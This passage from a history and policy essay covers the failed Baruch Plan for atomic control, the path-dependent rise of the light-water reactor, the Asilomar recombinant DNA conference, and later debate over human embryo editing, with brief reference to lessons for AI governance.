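However generous the American offer, international control required Stalin's agreement. The Soviet bomb programme had started during the war, and Stalin sped it up after Hiroshima. The archival historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe draw on, including David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok, and Campbell Craig with Sergey Radchenko, describe him as fully committed to getting the bomb and think he was unlikely to accept control in any form. He had agreed to the UN commission, but joining it required little of him and gave him a chance to learn about the American programme. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. That is one participant's recollection, but it fits what Stalin did.

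The United States was not ready to disarm first either. It had sent most of its soldiers home and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with conventional forces, so many officials saw the bomb as a substitute for an army. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the country could safely offer and preferred no deal to a weaker one. By mid-1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement, the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Historians disagree about whether Baruch meant the plan seriously. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* treats it as a serious early attempt at international control, while the historian Shane Maddock has been cited for the view that Baruch designed it as a propaganda ploy.

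Verification would have remained a problem even with better intentions. Inspections thorough enough to convince the United States that there were no secret Soviet plants would also have produced a list of targets. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about this, because several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The Acheson–Lilienthal scheme would have required fewer inspectors, but the Authority would still have needed the right to resurvey any region as knowledge improved.

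Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that removing any one cause would not have prevented it. The evidence supports them, with some caution about the Soviet side, on which they found much less historical research. Washington had a policy window for proposing control from late 1945 until perhaps mid-1946, but there is no good evidence that one ever opened in Moscow. The technical window was much wider, since there were few plants and uranium was a usable bottleneck. Given the mistake about denaturing, however, the Authority would have had to keep more of the industry under its direct control than the consultants hoped.

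### What each alternative needs to be true

The easiest alternative to imagine is that Truman appoints someone other than Bernard Baruch and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan goes to the UN unchanged. To create an international authority this way, Congress would have had to trust a less conservative negotiator, and Stalin would have had to let an international body own Soviet uranium mines while American factories went on making bombs. Congress might have done so, but nothing in the histories suggests that Stalin would have. The negotiations would probably have been longer and more polite, but still have failed.

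Approaching the Soviet Union earlier might have avoided some of the suspicion. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on control before anyone used the weapon. This could have worked only if Stalin wanted a bomb mainly because his allies had kept theirs secret from him. It also required Churchill and Roosevelt to take Bohr's advice, and neither came close to doing so. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

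If the United States had instead stopped making bombs at the start of the talks, an American president would have had to accept Soviet superiority on the ground in Europe without knowing whether Soviet scientists had stopped as well. The halt would also have had to change Stalin's mind, although he wanted his own bomb and did not seem to fear an arms race.

Other possibilities depend more on different circumstances than on a different decision. Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe add that control might have been possible if the two countries had been equally strong, if they had clashed less over Europe and Asia, or if their leaders had cared much more about the distant dangers of an arms race. They also consider the use of force. The United States had only 13 bombs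 at the end of 1947 and knew little about where the Soviet plants were. A successful strike would have required far better intelligence and a public willing to fight another major war, probably with much of Europe under Soviet occupation.

None of these makes 1946 a near miss in the strict sense, because no one has shown that the Soviet government seriously considered an international authority and only narrowly rejected it.

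A smaller domestic window did produce a result. In August 1946, after a long fight over how much power the military should have, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put American atomic energy under a civilian commission that lasted until the mid-1970s. Only Congress and the president had to agree to the act. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, American scientists spent far more effort that year on winning civilian control at home than on analysing the plans for international control.

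### What later writers have taken from it

Zaidi and Dafoe draw one fairly hopeful lesson, that officials will consider schemes they would normally dismiss as naive when a technology is spectacular and the international order already seems broken. They also warn that this support disappears quickly. Pragmatic politicians such as Baruch could back international control because it was popular, or because they expected to blame the other side when it failed, and they dropped it once the drawbacks seemed too great. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise reformers to build broad coalitions and to include sceptical legislators from the beginning, which Secretary of State James Byrnes failed to do in 1945. They also suggest seeking allies among officials about to retire. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, presented his case for an agreement with Moscow just before he left office, when he had little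 to lose.

This advice might have improved American policy in 1946, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably would not have produced a treaty. They also warn against generalizing from one episode, and list many ways AI differs from atomic energy. Private companies lead its development, research is spread across many countries, and the technology already has great commercial value. Limits on AI are also likely to be harder to verify. Other differences could make agreement easier. The great powers now know much more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and in 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe judged great-power relations to be less zero-sum than they were in the 1940s.

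*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Benjamin Boudreaux, for example, argues that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The 1946 dispute over the order of disclosure is good evidence for this. Others have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control for AI. Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, and the later history of nuclear control gives this some support.

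### The narrower treaty of 1968

In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the Authority the consultants had wanted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the agency check that their civil nuclear material stayed in civil use. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Under the treaty, only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 counted as nuclear powers.

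By then Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries. The negotiators had avoided the main disputes of 1946 by asking much less of these two countries, neither of which had to give up its bombs first or open its weapons plants to inspectors.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspecting nuclear plants that remain in national hands. Barnard and colleagues had thought such inspections could never give adequate security by themselves. Nearly every country has joined, and most have never built a bomb, though many had other reasons for restraint, such as American military protection. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside and acquired weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme whose extent inspectors discovered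 only after the Gulf War of 1991.

The superpowers also found later opportunities to limit their own forces. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI points to the SALT agreements of the 1970s as evidence that bitter rivals could still cooperate, but concedes that the agreements did not fully succeed in reducing nuclear arsenals. By then it was too late to set up a world authority while only one country had bombs to hand over, and negotiators could only limit how many weapons there were and how many countries had them.

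## How the light-water reactor became the standard

In 1946, engineers could think of several quite different ways to build a nuclear power station. By the end of the 1960s, utilities in the United States and much of Western Europe were buying the light-water reactor, which the US Navy had developed to power submarines. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that the light-water reactor won largely because of this naval start, despite its reputation as an inferior design.

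Between about 1950 and 1963, officials and companies made a series of decisions that favored the light-water reactor, often with other aims in mind. No government set out to choose a standard power reactor for the world. The case is therefore a good test of whether early public choices can set a technology's path, and of whether anyone could have recognized this at the time.

### The designs on offer

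In a reactor, uranium atoms split, releasing heat and neutrons that split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that the reaction keeps going, and a coolant to carry the heat away. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Ordinary water also absorbs some of the neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium, which is expensive to make and contains more of the isotope that splits easily.

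The light-water reactor's main rivals could run on natural uranium. Canada built its Candu reactors around heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water, but it makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water and is costly to separate. Britain and France began with gas-graphite reactors, in which graphite slows the neutrons and carbon dioxide carries away the heat.

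Early cost estimates were little help in choosing a reactor design. In 1954 the engineer Theodore Stern summarised American studies of several designs. He put the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour for a boiling-water reactor, 6.8 for a pressurised-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. The first two are the light-water types. Stern warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of uncertainty. Three years later, four senior industry figures were still debating in the trade journal *Nucleonics* whether to use natural or enriched uranium.

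### From submarines to power stations

A diesel submarine needs air for its engine. After World War II, the US Navy worked on diesels that recycled their exhaust or drew air through a snorkel. It also worked on nuclear power, under an officer named Hyman Rickover. Water-cooled reactors were compact enough to fit in a hull, and Rickover chose one by about 1950, before engineers had finished studying other options. The navy launched its first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, in January 1954.

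The light-water reactor moved from naval to civilian use almost by accident. Rickover also wanted to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier, but in 1953 that project was in trouble. As a fallback he proposed a civilian power station, which would teach him things he could use if the carrier project were revived. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency Congress had created in 1946, wanted more research first but lost the argument. The plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957.

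Federal money supported the development of nuclear power. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) puts the Atomic Energy Commission's research at about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about a tenth by the early 1960s. Power reactors took around 40 per cent of the commission's share. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The department estimates that this protection was worth at least as much, up to 2005, as the commission's entire spending on civilian power reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though it calls the figure highly uncertain. Much of this support was open to any reactor design, but light water was the one with working hardware and experienced suppliers. By the end of 1960, the navy had 13 nuclear ships afloat and 33 under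 construction, and Westinghouse and General Electric had finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

The European orders owed much to American subsidies. In 1958 six Western European countries set up a joint atomic agency, Euratom. Their only home-grown reactor technology was French gas-graphite, and the French saw Euratom partly as a way to spread it across the continent. But the United States would subsidise only reactor types that Americans had tested at home, which considerably helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries.

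In 1963 General Electric announced a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, under a turnkey contract, which fixed the price in advance and made the company pay for any overrun. It promised power at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 per cent below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965. Cowan notes that Europeans' willingness to drop gas-graphite reactors made light water look sound to American utilities, while the rush of American orders looked to Europeans like proof of a breakthrough.

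Hardly any of the confidence in light-water reactors came from experience. In 1968, the largest one with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. The industry historians Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian therefore put more weight on expectations than on learning. In their account, manufacturers kept saying that the next, bigger generation would be much cheaper, and utilities believed them.

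### When it could have gone differently

The decision of 1953 is the best candidate for an open window. There was no civilian power station to protect, and the responsible agency preferred to wait. The decision came closer to going the other way than anything in the weapons talks of 1946, because people with some authority favoured the alternative. But the alternative was more research, which might have led back to light water. The navy would also have kept paying Westinghouse to learn about water-cooled reactors, whatever happened on land. Delay was politically unattractive too, because Washington wanted to show that American atomic technology could compete with that of other countries.

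A clause treating all reactor designs alike would have been easy to write into the terms of the Euratom subsidies. But the United States had no obvious reason to pay for French reactors, so European governments would probably have had to make the change and fund it themselves.

After 1963, how open the choice of reactor remained depended on the country. American utilities had begun to commit to light water, and a rival design would have had to beat a fixed price that did not reflect the plants' real cost. France kept its gas-graphite design until 1969. Britain ordered advanced gas-cooled reactors, a later version of its own design, from 1965 and turned to light water much later, while Canada never switched. A government willing to keep paying for its own engineers and factories could still abandon light water, or avoid it, long after the American market had settled.

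People at the time saw parts of this. French officials understood what was at stake in Euratom, and the Atomic Energy Commission worried about building too soon. But Rickover was thinking about aircraft carriers when he proposed Shippingport. No one presented the steps as a single choice among reactor types until Cowan reconstructed them more than thirty years later.

### Why an early push counts for more

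The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows how timing can matter so much. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red ball represents an order for a light-water reactor, and each blue ball an order for a gas-graphite reactor. Every order makes another of the same kind more likely.

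If *r* of the *n* balls are red, the next draw is red with probability *r/n*. The expected red share after that draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n

so on average the share stays where it is. The expected final share is therefore always the current share. At one ball each, red can expect to end with 50 per cent. If a government adds one red ball at that point, red has two balls out of three and its expected final share rises to 66.7 per cent. If the government waits until there are 50 of each, the same ball gives red 51 out of 101, or 50.5 per cent. To match the effect of the one early ball it would now have to add 50.

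Luck also matters less when there are more balls at the start. With one ball each, any final share between zero and 100 per cent is equally likely. With 50 each, the final share will nearly always be between 40 and 60 per cent.

In this simple urn, the shares settle down and both colours survive. A single winner requires stronger feedback, so that a technology with a big enough lead attracts even people who would otherwise prefer its rival. Arthur built a model of this kind in 1983. In it, two equally large groups of buyers arrive in random order. One group prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but both technologies improve as more people adopt them. Each buyer has to choose on arrival because their old machine has worn out.

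In the numerical version that Puffert reproduces, one group of buyers starts with a payoff of 10 from technology A and 8 from B, and the other group has the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff for everyone. While the two are close, people buy the one they prefer, and the lead moves back and forth like the score in a coin-tossing game. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, buyers who initially preferred B also get a higher payoff from A, so everyone buys A from then on and its lead keeps growing. In a coin-tossing game, one side or the other eventually gets that far ahead, so one technology is certain to take the market, but nobody can say in advance which.

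The window closes differently here than in the urn model, where each adoption matters a little less than the one before. In this version of Arthur's model only the lead counts, so a tie after a hundred adoptions is as open as a tie at the start, and a run of similar buyers can then decide the outcome quickly. After that, a small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect, while a very large one may drive out the winner instead of restoring a balance. Arthur advised governments with a clear favourite to "tilt" the process at the outset, but added that they often can't tell which technology will prove worthwhile, and that exploring many of them is expensive.

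The model also depends on the gains from adoption continuing. Arthur noted that if they level off, two technologies may share the market. For reactors, they seem to have levelled off quickly. The economist Martin Zimmerman estimated that completing a first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and completing a second cut it by only another 4 per cent. On those figures, the builders of a rival reactor would have learned much of what light-water builders knew about construction after two or three plants. Light water's lead in orders, suppliers, trained staff and reputation would have been harder to overcome, which supports Bupp and Derian's emphasis on expectations.

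### Was light water the worse design?

Light water's early lead did harm only if another design was better. There is evidence that one was, but it is weaker than the usual account suggests. Cowan compared the performance of reactors worldwide up to 1987 and found that heavy water performed best, though he acknowledged that the figures did not allow for differences in regulation. Light water did much better when he averaged by country, mostly because Belgium and Sweden ran their plants extremely well, but it still trailed heavy water. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors started poorly but had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s.

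Performance also depended on who was running the plant. The lower of Cowan's two cost estimates for Candu assumes that the owner would manage it as well as the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro did. American light-water plants had mediocre output in the 1980s, but since about 2000 they have produced roughly 90 per cent of what they could at full power all year. So part of the gap that Cowan measured came from management rather than the reactor.

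The question is harder still because he defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. Nobody can observe that, because the rivals never got the decades of orders and repairs that improved light-water reactors. Heavy water may well have been better, but if the world had standardised on gas-graphite in 1955, that decision might now be the textbook example of choosing too early.

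### The objection from avoidable error

Critics of the QWERTY story think cases like this prove much less than people claim. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis sorted the claims into three degrees. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people took the worse path even though somebody knew, or could have found out, that a better one was available and feasible. Only the third is an error that a well-timed policy could have avoided, and Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing documentation of a market that had sustained one.

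Their main example is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two formats for home video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS arrived in the summer of 1977 with a longer recording time. Buyers preferred it, and despite Sony's early lead it was outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS.

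Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the theory. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A gives the first buyer a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's payoff starts at 4 and rises by 3. Each buyer picks A, although B would have the higher payoff after about 30 adoptions. They replied that this result requires an odd distribution of knowledge, in which buyers see only their own immediate payoff, while somebody else knows that B is better but passes up the profit from steering them towards it. If buyers knew that payoffs rise, they would all want to wait for others to adopt first.

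Arthur's assumptions address some of this criticism. He assumed that buyers cannot wait and that nobody owns or promotes the technologies. He told Liebowitz and Margolis in correspondence that he meant each adopter's payoff to depend only on the number of earlier adopters. Kenneth Arrow wrote in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers that the approach applies where people form expectations from limited information. Paul David went further and argued that the idea of third-degree path dependence does not withstand close examination. According to Puffert, the two sides were partly arguing about different things. David and Arthur mainly wanted to show that history can decide which of several outcomes occurs and who profits from it, while their critics were asking whether markets fail.

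The dispute between Arthur and his critics Liebowitz and Margolis matters for policy, and the reactor case fits neither side neatly. Arthur's assumption that nobody promotes the technologies fails, since General Electric and Westinghouse promoted light water hard. Their turnkey contracts were the sort of early inducement that Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better product to offer. But these firms already had a head start, and they offered the contracts before anyone had the operating record to judge whose product was better. Video buyers could compare recording times in a shop, while a utility comparing reactors had to wait years for each one to be built and years more to see how well it ran.

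Liebowitz and Margolis mention nuclear plants among the supposed historical accidents but do not work through the case. On their scale, the choice of light water looks like second-degree path dependence at most, because Stern's figures of 1954 gave nobody good grounds for rejecting it. But there may have been a different, avoidable error. In a later theoretical paper, Cowan studied technologies of unknown merit, where each trial both improves a technology and shows how good it is. Private buyers try too few alternatives because the knowledge they gain benefits others. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would count as third-degree, since a central planner could pay for more trials. By that standard, Washington's mistake in 1953 was to stop comparing designs so early, when the Atomic Energy Commission had asked it to wait. Nobody has shown whether the extra trials would have repaid their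 cost.

In a 1998 encyclopedia entry, the critics Liebowitz and Margolis wrote that claims of harmful lock-in lacked empirical support in private markets, but that less was known about other settings. The light-water reactor's naval origins, federal demonstration plant and export subsidy belong largely to those other settings, so the lack of proven errors in private markets is weak evidence that governments made none.

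### Redirecting research with a temporary subsidy

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to research. In its model, an economy can produce goods with a clean technology or a dirty one, and scientists choose which to improve. They earn more from improving the one that is already more advanced and has the bigger market, so if the dirty technology starts ahead, research keeps going into it and its lead grows.

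A temporary subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Once the clean technology has caught up enough, scientists find it more profitable to work on even without the subsidy. Acemoglu and colleagues combine the subsidy with a carbon tax to limit pollution in the meantime. The longer the subsidy is delayed, the further the clean technology has to catch up, because the dirty technology keeps improving.

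As a hypothetical example, suppose that research makes a technology 2 per cent more productive each year, and that the dirty technology is 1.5 times as productive as the clean one. If all research moves to the clean technology now, it catches up in about 20 years. If the government waits ten years first, the dirty technology becomes 1.8 times as productive, and catching up takes about 30 years. The delay therefore adds ten years of subsidy, during which the economy grows more slowly because its scientists are improving the less productive technology.

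The result rests on strong assumptions. The two technologies must be close substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, growth in clean production also raises demand for the dirty kind, and a temporary subsidy is not enough. In the basic model, an advance in one technology does not help the other, so switching looks harder than it would be if engineers could apply their knowledge of one to the other. The government must also keep the subsidy going long enough, even when ministers and budgets change.

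The planner in this model knows from the start which technology is clean. That is a reasonable assumption for carbon emissions but not for reactors in the 1950s, because all the designs made electricity from uranium and their differences in cost and reliability were still guesses. The navy's programme worked roughly as a temporary push can in the model, drawing engineers and money towards one design until private firms carried on by themselves, and it would have worked just as well for a bad design.

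## The Asilomar conference and later attempts to repeat it

The officials and companies that made light water the standard reactor mostly had other aims. The biologists who met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, knew they were writing rules for a technique that had hardly begun. They had already put off some of their own experiments for about seven months, although there had been no accident and no law required it. Scientists have since tried to act equally early on two other techniques, editing human embryos and building mirror-image bacteria, but conditions were less favourable in both cases.

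### Joining DNA from different species

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1972 a doctoral student in San Francisco isolated an enzyme, EcoRI, that cuts DNA at a specific sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces with matching ends will join, whatever organism they came from. Researchers could put a toad gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to one another, and then put the plasmid into *E. coli*. As the bacteria multiplied, they copied the toad gene too.

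The choice of bacterium caused much of the worry. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread far beyond the laboratory. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had met this objection before EcoRI. In 1971 he planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the result into *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. The fullest account of what followed is Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, when it issued its rules, so he was not a neutral historian.

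In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a research meeting in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. On the last morning, the participants decided in about half an hour to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published a one-page letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. Its eleven signatories admitted they were judging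 "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Berg and Singer, two of the conference's organisers, write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that every laboratory observed the pause, but they cite no audit. Biologists had not always kept such promises. The NIH had recently begun asking outside researchers to sign a memorandum of precautions before it would share certain viruses, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them failed to honour it.

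### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists from 13 countries came to Asilomar. They had almost no data on the hazards, and the experiments that could have supplied the data were the ones suspected of being dangerous. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out their solution, which was to let most work go ahead under four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk, and to revise the estimates as people learned more.

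| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards small and fairly well understood | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to cause more disease or to behave differently in nature | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria and gene carriers that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
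| High | Possible harm severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria and carriers |

Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature usually required only minimal containment. Work with DNA from mammals, especially primates, required moderate containment because the DNA might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The statement deferred a few experiments, including copying toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous microbes.

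Biological containment, the use of weakened organisms, made the compromise workable. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued that researchers should use bacteria and carriers that would die if they escaped. One group at the conference designed a safer virus on paper overnight.

People often remember the agreement as more harmonious than it was. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the strict categories one working group had proposed. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might write their rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to write the rules themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and Berg called the final vote as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people voted against the statement,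 including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording.

The next day the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. They bound only NIH-funded research (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*), but other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants, and most companies chose to comply.

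### Why it was possible so early

Many of the field's leading researchers could fit into one converted chapel, and most of them depended on public money. The NIH funded laboratories across the United States and some in Europe, so it could enforce a rule without a new law by threatening to withdraw grants. The Medical Research Council was a similar public funder in Britain, and it had set up its own working party after the 1974 letter.

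Commercial interests were weak because companies had no recombinant DNA products to sell. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the technique had no practical application yet. Some companies were already interested, however, and Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle each had a scientist at the conference. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living organisms made by genetic engineering, and by the mid-1980s companies were selling a growing range of products.

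It also mattered who signed the 1974 letter. According to the history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Boyer and Cohen were not on the original planning committee but decided to sign. They could have done the kind of experiments they were asking others to postpone. A conference was due within months, so nobody had to give up the work indefinitely.

Congress found it harder to act. In 1977 and 1978 four committees held hearings, and members proposed measures that ranged from licensing laboratories to banning the research until someone had assessed its risks. One major bill in each chamber cleared its full committee, but neither reached the floor. A 1980 bill that would have required private laboratories to report their work also failed. Congress therefore came fairly close to passing a national statute, while the NIH's narrower rules needed only an agency decision.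 Some towns and states passed their own rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the question just as the NIH published its guidelines, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the debate there turned laboratory safety into a matter of urban public health.

### How the rules were loosened

The Asilomar statement had promised revision, but the 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for it. At a meeting in Falmouth in 1977, scientists dismissed the fear that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until December 1978. The struggle had lasted so long that someone sent the health secretary a mock telegram from the Vatican announcing "Habemus regimen recombinatum", as Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

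The guidelines changed faster once they had a revision procedure. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the E. coli strain K-12, which researchers used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work. Two biologists, one of them the Asilomar organiser David Baltimore, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that took NIH money. The committee was still meeting in 1990, and its guidelines still contained parts of the 1975 agreement. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some high schools taught them.

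### Criticism, and the case for rules that can be relaxed

Berg chose the final guest list, and nearly everyone on it was a molecular biologist. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that the field could not regulate itself wisely and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the statement, later regretted the absence of ecologists. The narrow membership probably helped the conference agree in three and a half days, but it postponed the public argument, which then took about five years to settle.

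The organisers also left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer defend this as a deliberate choice, made partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. The containment levels were designed for accidents and could not stop somebody who wanted to make a dangerous organism. In June 1982 the NIH's committee considered adding a ban on weapons work but refused, because it thought the 1972 international convention already covered the subject. That may have been legally sound, but it left deliberate misuse entirely to the convention.

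The most obvious criticism of Asilomar is that the danger never appeared. Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health after twenty years and millions of experiments, and they accepted that those who had seen no risk had been right. Researchers had needed scarce high-containment laboratories for work that turned out to be harmless. Because no dangerous organism emerged, nobody knows whether the precautions would have stopped one.

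Berg and Singer reply that the right response to ignorance is to start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence arrives. They contrast this approach with environmental rules that governments introduce only after a disaster, or keep long after a risk has proved minimal. Their argument is close to Collingridge's advice to choose decisions that are easy to correct, and it is convincing given what people knew in 1975. But the phrase "timely relaxation" overstates how quickly the rules were corrected. The main fear had faded in 1977, yet the rules hardly changed until the end of 1978. Relaxing them might have taken even longer if Congress had written the containment levels into law.

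The approach also requires a safe way to test whether the feared risks are real. After Asilomar, researchers could do this by studying weakened bacteria behind air locks. Neither of the later cases offers an equally good method.

### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child and its descendants inherit the change. Scientists objected to it long before they could do it well. In 1995 Berg and Singer reported that many of their colleagues thought nobody should consider it without indisputable medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. The question became practical in the 2010s with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point and is much easier to use than earlier methods.

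In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington, with David Baltimore as chair of the organising committee. Its closing statement accepted laboratory research but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers also wanted to revisit the matter regularly, much as the Asilomar organisers had in 1975.

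The statement was not binding. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos that he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. An amendment to China's criminal law that took effect in 2021 punishes the implantation of edited embryos. In the United States the main barrier is a budget clause, first passed in December 2015, that stops the drug regulator from considering applications. Congress has to keep renewing it. According to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026), 70 countries have laws against the practice.

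The births were a focusing event that opened a policy window in China, as the change to its law shows. The technical window has stayed open too, because starting a pregnancy requires a fertility clinic, which a government can inspect and license. Research is also easier to separate from use than it was in 1975. *Trust in Science* points out that recombinant DNA research itself involved microbes that could escape and multiply. An edited embryo in a dish cannot spread, and most countries that allow such research do not let the embryo develop past 14 days.

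The debate over human embryo editing in 2015 resembled Asilomar in that a prominent group of scientists was worried and there was little direct commercial interest, in this case in edited babies. But researchers all over the world were using CRISPR, while the work discussed at Asilomar was confined to a small circle of laboratories. Embryo editing also had no dominant funder, because patients pay for much fertility treatment themselves, and a funder can't threaten to withdraw research grants from a clinic that takes none.

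Companies have since become interested in embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes reports in 2025 that three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering it for use in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. She told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that it might be time to reconsider the taboo. Undark also describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, held partly to bring investors and companies together. One speaker predicted that future historians would single out the meeting as the moment when humans took control of their own evolution. If he is right, somebody recognised this critical juncture at the time, but conference speakers make such predictions fairly often.

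The technical case for a ban is also changing. CRISPR-Cas9 can cause large unintended changes in embryos, including the loss of a whole chromosome. Two studies that Hunt reported in July 2026 used base editing, which alters a single letter of DNA, and achieved much greater precision. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist who was not involved in the studies, thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a non-starter, but now considers medical use possible. Other safety problems remain.

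Under Asilomar's logic, better evidence is a reason to relax a rule. But the new studies address only the safety condition set in 2015, and more precise editing is not evidence that society agrees to its use. There is also no graduated trial like the one the NIH ran with *E. coli*. Laboratory work can reduce the uncertainty, but the first real test of long-term safety would be on a child, who cannot consent and may pass the change on.

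### Mirror-image bacteria

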